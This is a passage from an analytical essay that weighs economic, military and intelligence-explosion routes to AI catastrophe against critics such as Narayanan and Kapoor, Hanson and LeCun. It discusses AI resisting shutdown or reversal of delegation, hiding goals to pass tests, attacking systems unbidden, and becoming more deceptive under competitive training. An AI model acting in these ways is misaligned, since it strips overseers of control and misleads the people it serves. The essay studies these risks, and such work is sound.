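| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms, then a cyberattack | No | Collapse |

### How much AI does the route need?

All five versions still reach their conclusions without an intelligence explosion. The invented country's banks only needed AI that was cheaper than analysts, whether engineers took five years or fifty to build it. Christiano does expect an explosion. In comments under his essay, he wrote that the gradual stage might look brief to an onlooker because a "singularity" would follow soon afterwards (Christiano, 2019). But he had tried to describe that stage in a way that would be reasonably accurate whatever his views on the singularity.

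D2 is still a very large assumption. For people to lose their leverage, AI has to replace most human work, including the work that keeps the state running. Replacing only part of it could give the remaining workers more leverage because, as in Amdahl's law, the part that isn't automated limits the whole. If AI ran every part of a port except the repair of its cranes, a few dozen mechanics could close the port by striking, so they could demand very high wages.

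This is close to assuming human-level AI, but not quite the same. Thousands of specialised systems could take over one occupation at a time, so no single system has to match a person at everything. But the AI has to be cheap, and so do the robots for physical work. Most people would consider a model that could do any desk job for $500 an hour human-level, but it would put few people out of work.

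So anyone who doubts that AI will ever match people at most jobs can reject the economic route for that reason alone. Slow adoption, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect, would delay D2 but wouldn't refute it. The economic route doesn't need an intelligence explosion, but it does need AI that can do most jobs, and such AI could probably do AI research too, which would make E1 true.

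### What wins customers and votes

Some companies already hand a great deal of work to AI. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes most of the code. That supports the first half of D1, but a company may automate just because AI is convenient. The danger also depends on what sort of AI does well in a competitive market, which El and Zou (2025) investigated experimentally in *Moloch's Bargain*.

El and Zou took two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and gave them three jobs: selling electronics from real product descriptions, campaigning for real candidates, and posting about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing messages, and an audience of 20 invented characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, on the audience's comments as well. They then tested it on about a thousand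 new items per job and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims. They had instructed the models to stay truthful.

With training on the comments, the results were as follows:

| Job and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
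| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across all checks and both models, misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama on social media, where the model became both more popular and more truthful.

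El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, which sound more alarming than the absolute changes would. The 188.6% rise in disinformation means that the share of Qwen's posts containing it rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama.

When El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales pitches, 56.2% of the 925 choices went to the trained Llama, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to the simulated audience. It is less clear whether the false claims caused the gain. The simulated customers also couldn't return a product, sue the seller or remember the lie next time, all of which real sellers have to worry about. The experiment is modest evidence for Hendrycks's claim that competition can select for dishonesty, but it isn't evidence that companies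 are giving up decisions, which D1 also requires.

### A hiring gap and a loss of leverage

The best data on D2 so far concern jobs, especially those of young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but detected no fall in total employment.

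Other evidence suggests that AI may not be the main cause of the decline in youth hiring. According to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US give the largest estimate, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups think the gap comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and they name AI only as a possible cause.

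Even if AI caused all of this, it would fall far short of D2. The missing jobs amount to roughly 1% of American employment. A 23-year-old who can't find an office job can still vote, and the government still needs everyone else's taxes. None of these studies measured political leverage.

The hiring gap could matter more for D4. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and students to stop investing in skills that AI may soon make useless, even before it does. If law firms stop training beginners now, fewer experienced lawyers will be able to take the work back from AI in twenty years.

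Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring leverage itself by tracking labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. Tracking how much government revenue still comes from wages, and whether strikes still win concessions, would also help. If strikes began to fail across many industries because AI could do the work, that would be much better evidence for D2 than a fall in hiring.

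### Why rising wages don't settle it

People have feared for two centuries that machines would make workers useless, but wages have risen enormously in that time. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complicated work around them, which AI may also be able to do.

They also draw a curve, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. For example, if AI takes over a hospital's paperwork and the reading of scans, the hospital can treat more patients, but only if it finds more nurses, so it pays nurses more. If someone then builds a robot nurse that costs $2 an hour, few hospitals will pay a human much more than that for the same work.

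Wages could therefore rise early in the process whether or not a collapse was coming, and we can't tell from the historical record which path we are on. But the curve doesn't show that the collapse will come either, because it depends on the assumption that the share of tasks only people can do will shrink to zero. Anyone who doubts D2 will reject that assumption.

### Cheap to keep, expensive to consult

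Owners could presumably tell their AI to leave the drinking water alone, a point Christiano raised with Critch in an online exchange. If every firm's AI really served its shareholders, he asked, when would it start using resources in ways that harmed them? An AI chief executive could explain the danger to its board and try to reach an agreement with the other firms. Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little for competition to prevent it.

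A simple calculation supports his view that the cost would be small. Suppose two automated economies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other diverts 1% of that investment to its people and grows by 9.9%. After a century, the first would be less than 10% larger than the second.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he thought ignoring human values could give a large advantage early on. He was especially concerned about the time it takes to consult people. A board that insists on regular meetings with its AI chief executive will lose business to a board that lets the AI act alone. Each board therefore asks for fewer meetings, even though it wishes they would all slow down. Governments have a similar problem. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated firms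 and boom, so stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence.

Both men may be right. Keeping people fed and housed could take few resources, even if keeping them in charge would take a great many. In that case, Critch's ending, in which people run out of water and air, is much less likely than one in which they live comfortably but decide nothing. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". In their "absolute" version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, which they think could plausibly lead to extinction. For that to happen, people would have to lose their property, benefits and legal protection as well as their jobs.

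Neither inequality nor relative disempowerment is extinction, but a permanent loss of human control would still count as an existential catastrophe. If a few hundred owners were still giving the orders, humanity would not have lost control altogether. Owners also quarrel and die, which would give everyone else some chance of regaining power. The economic route could therefore be an existential risk without leading to extinction, but only if D4 is true.

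### Would a well-behaved AI warn us?

People who rely on AI for advice could ask it whether they were losing control. In the comments under Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that this makes a long period of partial control unlikely. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo things like manipulation by social networks. If they have already lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose almost all control.

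A warning doesn't help people who can't act on it. Fishing fleets can know that they are emptying a sea and still carry on, because any fleet that stops leaves the fish to the others. AI might help with this too, by negotiating agreements and checking that everyone keeps them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with the pace of competition. This makes D3 much less certain. But AI's help depends on it staying honest while companies compete to sell it, and El and Zou's results are a reason to worry about that.

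### When it would be too late

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons for believing D4. Once people have delegated all their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way of getting it done. The AI employees could also stop anyone who tried to reverse the delegation, and he expects they would want to.

If AI employees would resist being replaced, they have misaligned goals, so this reason relies on a premise of the explosion route. Dependence needs no such premise, but it only makes going back a hardship, and people have often endured severe hardship for self-government. For the loss to be permanent, something has to defeat every attempt to reverse it. Rival states might overwhelm any country that gave up its AI, or a government with automated police might put down any revolt. Shulman complained that Christiano's wording led readers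 to overlook the role of force, since by that stage any effective army would consist of robots.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in their scenarios makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, so the spread of AI might stall, reverse or take different courses in different countries. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

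This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies will use their growing wealth to win over governments and the public. They also think intervention is still possible, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or taxing AI revenue, but warn that such measures will be much less effective if only some countries adopt them. But Jedlička is right that we can't infer from a trend in technology how people will respond to it. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence is one sign that opposition has begun early.

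Strikes, tax revolts and soldiers' refusals to obey orders work only while a government still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so people have their best chance of preventing D4 before D2 comes true. No one knows whether they could still prevent it afterwards, because no government has yet been able to do without its people.

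## Comparing what the strongest critics accept and reject

An expert who dismisses a warning about AI may reject only one of its premises. For example, a critic who doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion (E3) may still fear a war between automated armies. Critics who never mention war have neither accepted nor rejected the argument about military competition.

### Machines that don't understand

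Mark Bishop replied to Hawking's BBC interview in 2014 with *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. He disagreed with Hawking because he thought computers would never have all the abilities of the human mind. But he agreed that AI may threaten humanity's future, because even limited machines could do so, for instance as autonomous weapons.

Bishop accepts that if a program could reproduce the whole human mind, AI would design better AI and the process would eventually run away. He gives three reasons for thinking no program can. The first is that computers don't understand anything. He cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a program answers questions about Chinese stories correctly without understanding a word. The second is that computers aren't conscious, because if a robot running a program were conscious, a cup of tea would be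 too. The third, which he takes from the physicist Roger Penrose, is that computers lack mathematical insight.

The arguments about understanding and consciousness do little to weaken Hawking's argument from an intelligence explosion. The program in Searle's thought experiment gives the right answers even though, he argues, it doesn't understand them. If a machine without understanding could do AI research or take over a power grid as well as one that had it, we would be no safer.

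The argument about mathematics is easier to test because it seems to imply that there is work AI can't do. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude on the invariant subspace problem. The decades-old question is whether every transformation in a certain large class, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, keeps some smaller part of that space inside itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

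Penrose could reply that these proofs are not what he had in mind. He relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which says that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose thinks mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and so can't be following rules themselves. If a computer can check a proof line by line, a computer could in principle have found it by trying every possible proof in turn. That would usually take far too long, but AI now finds some of these proofs in days. Penrose may still be right about the human mind, but an AI doesn't have to escape Gödel's theorem to design a better way of training AI. His argument is no longer a good reason to doubt E1.

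The danger that remains on Bishop's view is military. He worries about weapons that fight without human intervention precisely because current AI is so unlike human intelligence. Poorly designed systems facing each other could escalate a dangerous situation into a catastrophe very quickly. This is M2 and much of M3, and Bishop concludes that AI may be an existential threat without ever becoming more intelligent than we are. The best reply is that he moves from "catastrophic" to "existential" without arguing for M4. Even after the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled, about a billion people survive, and Bishop would have to explain why they could never rebuild.

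### What Thorstad leaves standing

Thorstad grants, "for the sake of argument", that AI may come close to human intelligence, because many AI researchers expect this and he wants to persuade them too. His five reasons for doubting sustained acceleration therefore don't depend on doubting E1.

Thorstad commends people who try to argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but their arguments still face his three hurdles. He points out that even someone who set off every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of causing an existential catastrophe, a view RAND's study also supports. He therefore rejects M4 as well, though he doesn't discuss whether automated armies would start a nuclear war.

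Thorstad also argues that if the danger is far off, there is reason to wait, because later generations will know more about it and have more money to spend on it. This argument is much weaker than when he made it, because AI now does much of the research at the companies that build it and may soon do nearly all of it. Thorstad may still be right about E3, but the AI in question now looks more like a successor to current models than an unknown future technology.

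Thorstad prefers to study ordinary risks, such as biased decisions, systems nobody can inspect, and distorted labour markets. He also describes how runaway economic growth caused by AI might leave a few technology companies in control of most of the world economy, while human workers might be unable to earn even a subsistence wage. One remedy is a "windfall clause", which commits a company in advance to sharing any profits above a certain level. Thorstad thinks such clauses would be less urgent if AI developed slowly, but still important. He therefore keeps a mild version of the worry behind D2, but does not say whether people would lose their political leverage.

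The best reply to Thorstad is that AI might be dangerous without far surpassing human intelligence, particularly if there were millions of copies. He answers that nobody has shown that AI would seek power on a catastrophic scale. That answer concerns E4 and E5, so his rejection of existential risk depends on more than his doubts about growth in intelligence.

### From capability to power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly deny E5. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades while people remain in control.

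Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but not that a capable AI will therefore become powerful. They think people who fear superintelligence have given up too early on keeping power away from AI, and focus instead on making sure a powerful AI would use its power well. They would rather limit AI's power in the first place. For example, companies can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs.

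Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the paperclip story, but it assumes that an AI which behaves well in small jobs will also behave well in big ones. An AI that was hiding its goals would pass the early tests. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

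They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the matter. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle the question. So they claim that nobody has established E4, not that it is false.

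In their view, the serious risks come from people and companies using AI for their own ends, including inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and the decline of democracy. They call these risks extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". That is close to D3. They reject D2, however, because they expect people to move into specifying and supervising AI's work, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines.

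Their position on D1 is mixed. They think market forces will mostly keep people in charge, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. In self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also cite social media, where competition made things worse and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. And they concede that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, that person will either start approving decisions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. Critch's story about company boards depends on the same problem.

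### How fast do people adopt AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against E5 relies heavily on slow adoption. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to reorganise them around the assembly line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of real cases, and failures like this make institutions cautious.

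The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply, argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors can open a chatbot without waiting for a hospital to buy a sepsis tool, and one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures often include mundane uses. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. All of these figures are too old to show how doctors use AI now.

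The AI Futures Project's stronger point is that its scenario depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies have expert staff and few regulations to slow them down, and Anthropic's heavy use of its own models supports this point. In the scenario, those companies then build a superintelligence that helps remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. But this last step assumes E3, so it gives anyone who rejects E3 no reason to accept E5.

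The two sides also disagree about whether the concept of superintelligence makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project replies that size has no single scale either, since a long, thin snake is bigger than a person in one way and smaller in another, yet a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than both. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because the teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The AI Futures Project replies that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit were just above the best performance so far.

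In Bankless' 2025 debate *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project defined superintelligence as AI that beats the best humans at every important intellectual task, even if only slightly. Narayanan asked why a slight advantage would speed anything up dramatically. Kokotajlo replied that a company whose AI researchers think 30 times as fast as people resembles one that works 30 times as fast with a thirtieth of the computing power. His group asked researchers how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down, and used this and other methods to estimate that AI research would go about 25 times as fast.

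Narayanan's argument about natural limits doesn't refute this, because the fast researchers needn't be much better than people at any single task. The weak point is the uncertainty about how well they could make up for the shortage of computing power, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't resolve with their data.

### Self-improvement without superintelligence

In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan took the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning. He said that companies could achieve it in the lab but that superintelligence wouldn't automatically follow.

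One reason is that the term covers very different things. An AI might try thousands of small changes to its own design and keep the ones that work, which Narayanan calls "glorified hyperparameter search". Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He also thinks that many obstacles lie outside the lab. Testing a new medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years however clever its inventor, and nobody will ever predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because it is chaotic. These examples show that intelligence can't speed up everything, but it could still speed up hacking, which doesn't require clinical trials.

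Narayanan's evidence on reliability is more useful. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. The second agent would complete ten tasks in a row only about 3% of the time. The team also measured whether agents still work after small changes, detect their own failures, and avoid serious damage when they fail.

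Low reliability gives companies a reason to keep people in charge, which counts against D1. It is less reassuring about attacks, since a hacker can fail nine times and get in on the tenth. It makes the military route more dangerous, because unreliable weapons make more of the mistakes that M3 describes.

Narayanan also argued that AI is much worse at tasks whose answers nobody can check, and that creativity is the clearest example. He said language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science, in which someone finds a surprising connection between distant fields. He allowed a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He presented his explanation as a hypothesis that needed testing.

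At least in mathematics, it is no longer true that AI is nowhere near the great feats of human creativity. The Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem are not narrow puzzles. In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model also produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026).

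Narayanan's broader claim about checkable tasks still holds, because people or computers can check a proof. But checking only shows whether a finished proof is correct. It gives little help in deciding which half-formed idea to pursue, so the AI must have had some way of choosing well. However, people had posed these problems long before, and choosing a good question may be harder than answering one. Anthropic's tests of research judgment suggest that this part of E1 was still missing in the spring.

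On the economic route, Narayanan concedes that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people is "already dystopian," even if the AI is aligned. He thinks it would damage human dignity and democratic government. He agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that the harm doesn't require misaligned goals, but unlike them, he is fairly confident that laws and politics can prevent it.

### Attackers and armies don't have to wait

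In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who can have powerful AI. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions wouldn't delay access for long. Governments could instead pay experts to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology. They point out that automatic tools for finding software bugs have outperformed people for years, and that free access to these tools turned out to help defenders. But they don't expect an easy transition. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds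 could bring down leading shopping sites, and the American government has a poor record on the coordinated work that better defences require.

The best reply to their denial of E5 starts from this concession. A misaligned AI that breaks into computers can attack a hospital or a bank that hasn't adopted it. The OpenAI agents that attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack had not first been given gradually more responsible work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the same defences would work against human criminals and misaligned AI. But slow adoption weakens this answer, because a hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI may also take ten years to adopt AI defences.

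The AI Futures Project adds that spam filters and software updates protect well against ordinary criminals but not against a determined national intelligence service. Besides using computer security, intelligence agencies try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. If AI became as formidable as such a service, we would similarly need to know that its goals were safe. How much this matters depends on how capable AI becomes, which brings the argument back to E3.

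Narayanan and Kapoor "explicitly exclude military AI" from the analysis in their 2025 essay because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures, though they call it an area of concern. The essay is therefore not evidence against the military route.

Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that the usual constraints on adopting AI are much weaker in armed forces. A company with a faulty chatbot may lose customers or face a lawsuit. But taxpayers bear the cost of a failed military project, and people on the battlefield suffer the consequences of a weapon's errors. Secrecy also makes these errors hard for outsiders to discover.

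The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Sullivan quotes, describes a race in which "speed wins" and says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Military exercises that use too little AI may have their funding reviewed. In 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies, to avoid depending on any one of them. The strategy strongly supports M1 because it gives rivalry as the reason for haste, but it doesn't show whether mistakes would reach nuclear weapons.

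### Losing out to competition

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that no single AI will suddenly improve itself and take over the world. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he doubted that AI progress would be "lumpy", that is, come in a few large leaps that could put one project far ahead. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away and that it was too early to put much effort into the risks.

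In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson ranks people's fears of AI from the most reasonable to the most overwrought, and puts the destruction of humanity at the overwrought end. When he polled his 77,000 Twitter followers, most who replied feared a sudden takeover more than anything he thought it reasonable to fear.

Hanson has been right so far that AI progress would not come in lumps large enough to put one project far ahead. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so no project has the lead that the classic explosion story requires. Hanson's estimate of a century looks much less accurate, now that AI proves famous theorems and does much of the work of AI research.

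Hanson accepts that AI may take people's jobs and eventually surpass us. He calls AIs our "mind children" and thinks much of the fear of them is prejudice or fear of change. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, often because of competition and chance rather than careful thought. Even without AI, our distant descendants might have values we would dislike. He also expects people who own other assets to do well in an economy where AI does the work, even if they don't own the AIs as slaves.

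Hanson accepts much of D1 and D2 but doesn't consider the result a catastrophe. A comfortable but permanent loss of control would still be existential, though someone who regards AIs as our children might be content with it. This disagreement is about what we should want, so better evidence about growth rates won't settle it.

The best reply to Hanson is that assets such as shares are worth something only if a court will recognise them and someone will enforce the court's decision. If AI did the policing and the fighting, human owners would depend on AI to keep respecting their property after the owners had stopped being useful or dangerous to anyone, and Hanson needs a reason to think it would.

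### Automation before an explosion

Ege Erdil, whose reply to Thorstad used economists' growth models, expects AI to automate a broad range of ordinary work before any software-only intelligence explosion. He had earlier debated AI timelines with Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil thought AI would take at least 30 to 35 years to transform economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed about whether the ability to act independently over long periods is much harder to build than specialised intelligence. If it is, an AI that could fully replace researchers could probably also do most other jobs.

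Erdil now expects this much sooner. In November 2026 his median estimate for full automation was 2040, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). His older estimate was for a different milestone, so we can't say exactly how far he has moved. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and anyone who cites him as a sceptic about the explosion should mention that estimate.

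Erdil's main forecast also makes the economic route more plausible. D2 requires AI that can do most human work, and he thinks there is an even chance of that by 2040. These estimates don't show whether he thinks people would then lose their political say (D3) or could regain it (D4). The best reply to his view of the explosion is that AI has so far accelerated research at Anthropic while most jobs elsewhere have changed little, which is the opposite of the order he expects. That may not last, since the company's computing power was growing at the same time.

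### Does AI have to want power?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, believes that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence but doubts that they will want to dominate us. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people seek power because they evolved as social animals who competed with one another. They see intelligence as a separate trait, which engineers can build without the desire to dominate. LeCun also rejects a sudden explosion, and told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive gradually.

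Bostrom and Omohundro's arguments about useful intermediate goals are meant to answer this. In an online exchange with LeCun in 2019, Russell gave the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. Nobody has given it a survival instinct, but it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if they do. LeCun replied that engineers would add safeguards to the robot's objective, and would correct the objective if the robot still behaved badly.

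This answer moves the disagreement to E6, the claim that people can't correct the mistake in time. LeCun's approach is how engineers normally work, and it will probably succeed if AI improves slowly and its faults appear early. It is less convincing if the AI can hide a fault or if the first serious failure is irreversible. Engineers can also easily reward the wrong thing, as the system that flipped the Lego brick showed.

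LeCun's argument does little to counter the risks from military and economic competition, because AI can cause harm in both areas without wanting power. For example, an automated missile battery can start a war, and a bank's lending software can put people out of work.

### Power that is already concentrated

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender object to talk of extinction for a different reason. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter's imagined future dangers distracted people from harms companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They held people and companies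 responsible for these harms, rather than machines, and asked for laws to make companies more transparent and accountable.

Gebru and Bender had earlier helped popularise the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, which they described as stitching words together without any reference to meaning. Like Bishop's argument about understanding, this description is little guide to what such a system can do, because a system that proves a theorem has proved it even if it works without reference to meaning.

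Gebru also objects to the technology itself. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she argues that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined purpose to test it against. She wants engineers to build systems for particular tasks instead. So she opposes building the kind of AI that the explosion route needs, because it can't meet a testing requirement that would apply equally to a bridge or a medicine.

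The harm that Gebru, Bender and their colleagues describe overlaps with D3, since a few powerful companies may already be serving themselves at everyone else's expense. These critics don't claim that the harm is permanent. The best reply to them is that a present harm doesn't make a future one less likely, and that concentrated power could be an early stage of the economic route. But someone can support their proposals without believing that concentrated power is such a stage.

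### The critics side by side

All seven positions reject E3 in some form, for reasons ranging from the nature of the mind to the price of computing power. None includes an argument against M1, M2 or M3, but only Bishop defends any of them.

In the table, "rejects" includes critics who think nobody has established the premise. "For argument" means a critic grants the premise only to see what would follow. "Does not address" means the critic takes no clear position in the works discussed above, and it doesn't count as agreement.

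| Premise | Bishop | Thorstad | Narayanan and Kapoor | Hanson | Erdil | LeCun | Gebru, Bender and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: AI does AI research without people | Rejects | Accepts for argument | Accepts in part | Does not address | Accepts, probably by about 2040 | Accepts, eventually | Does not address |
| E2: Each improvement speeds up the next | Accepts only if E1 is true | Rejects | Accepts for argument | Rejects for a single project | Accepts, if hardware grows too | Does not address | Does not address |
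| E3: Acceleration lasts until AI is far beyond us | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects a sudden, local explosion | Rejects as the likeliest path; 20% chance before 2029 | Rejects | Rejects |
| E4: The AI has misaligned goals | Does not address | Rejects on the scale required | Rejects as unproven | Accepts in part | Does not address | Rejects | Does not address |
| E5: Capability turns into power | Does not address | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects for a single AI | Does not address | Rejects | Does not address |
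| E6: People cannot correct the error in time | Does not address | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Does not address | Rejects | Does not address |
| M1: Rivalry gives AI a larger part in force | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
| M2: Speed takes decisions from people | Accepts | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
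| M3: Errors reach the most destructive weapons | Accepts in part | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
| M4: The damage is unrecoverable | Accepts, without an argument | Rejects | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
| D1: Competition hands work and decisions to AI | Does not address | Does not address | Accepts in part | Accepts in part | Accepts for work | Does not address | Does not address |
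| D2: People lose their leverage | Does not address | Does not address | Rejects | Accepts in part | Accepts that AI will do most work | Does not address | Does not address |
| D3: Institutions stop serving people | Does not address | Does not address | Accepts in part | Rejects | Does not address | Does not address | Accepts in part |
| D4: The loss cannot be reversed | Does not address | Does not address | Rejects | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |

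## Combining the routes without counting a premise twice

Someone who finds several of the routes partly convincing can't add up their probabilities to get a single figure for the danger, because the routes share some of their causes. AI Impacts points out in its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* that seemingly different arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence.

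### What the routes share

The most important shared cause is rivalry. Armies give AI a larger part in fighting because they fear other armies (M1), and firms hand it their work because competing firms already have (D1). Rivalry also makes E6 more likely to be true, though it isn't one of the explosion route's six premises. Suppose a company finds a fault in its AI and needs four months to trace the cause. If its closest competitor is three months behind, the company will lose its lead by stopping, so it has a reason to patch the fault and carry on. People are then less likely to correct a serious mistake in time.

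Intense rivalry makes all three routes more likely, so they are not independent.

Some versions of the routes also share the premise that AI has misaligned goals (E4). A reliable way to give AI the right goals would therefore weaken both the explosion route and the economic route as Christiano and Hendrycks describe it. It would do much less to reduce the risk from AI that obeys its owners or from weapons that work as intended.

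Rivalry comes in several kinds. A treaty between the United States and China might restrain their armies without stopping two banks from racing to automate their lending. Using a single figure for rivalry, as in the example below, means assuming that these kinds rise and fall together.

### From a race to an explosion, and from fear to war

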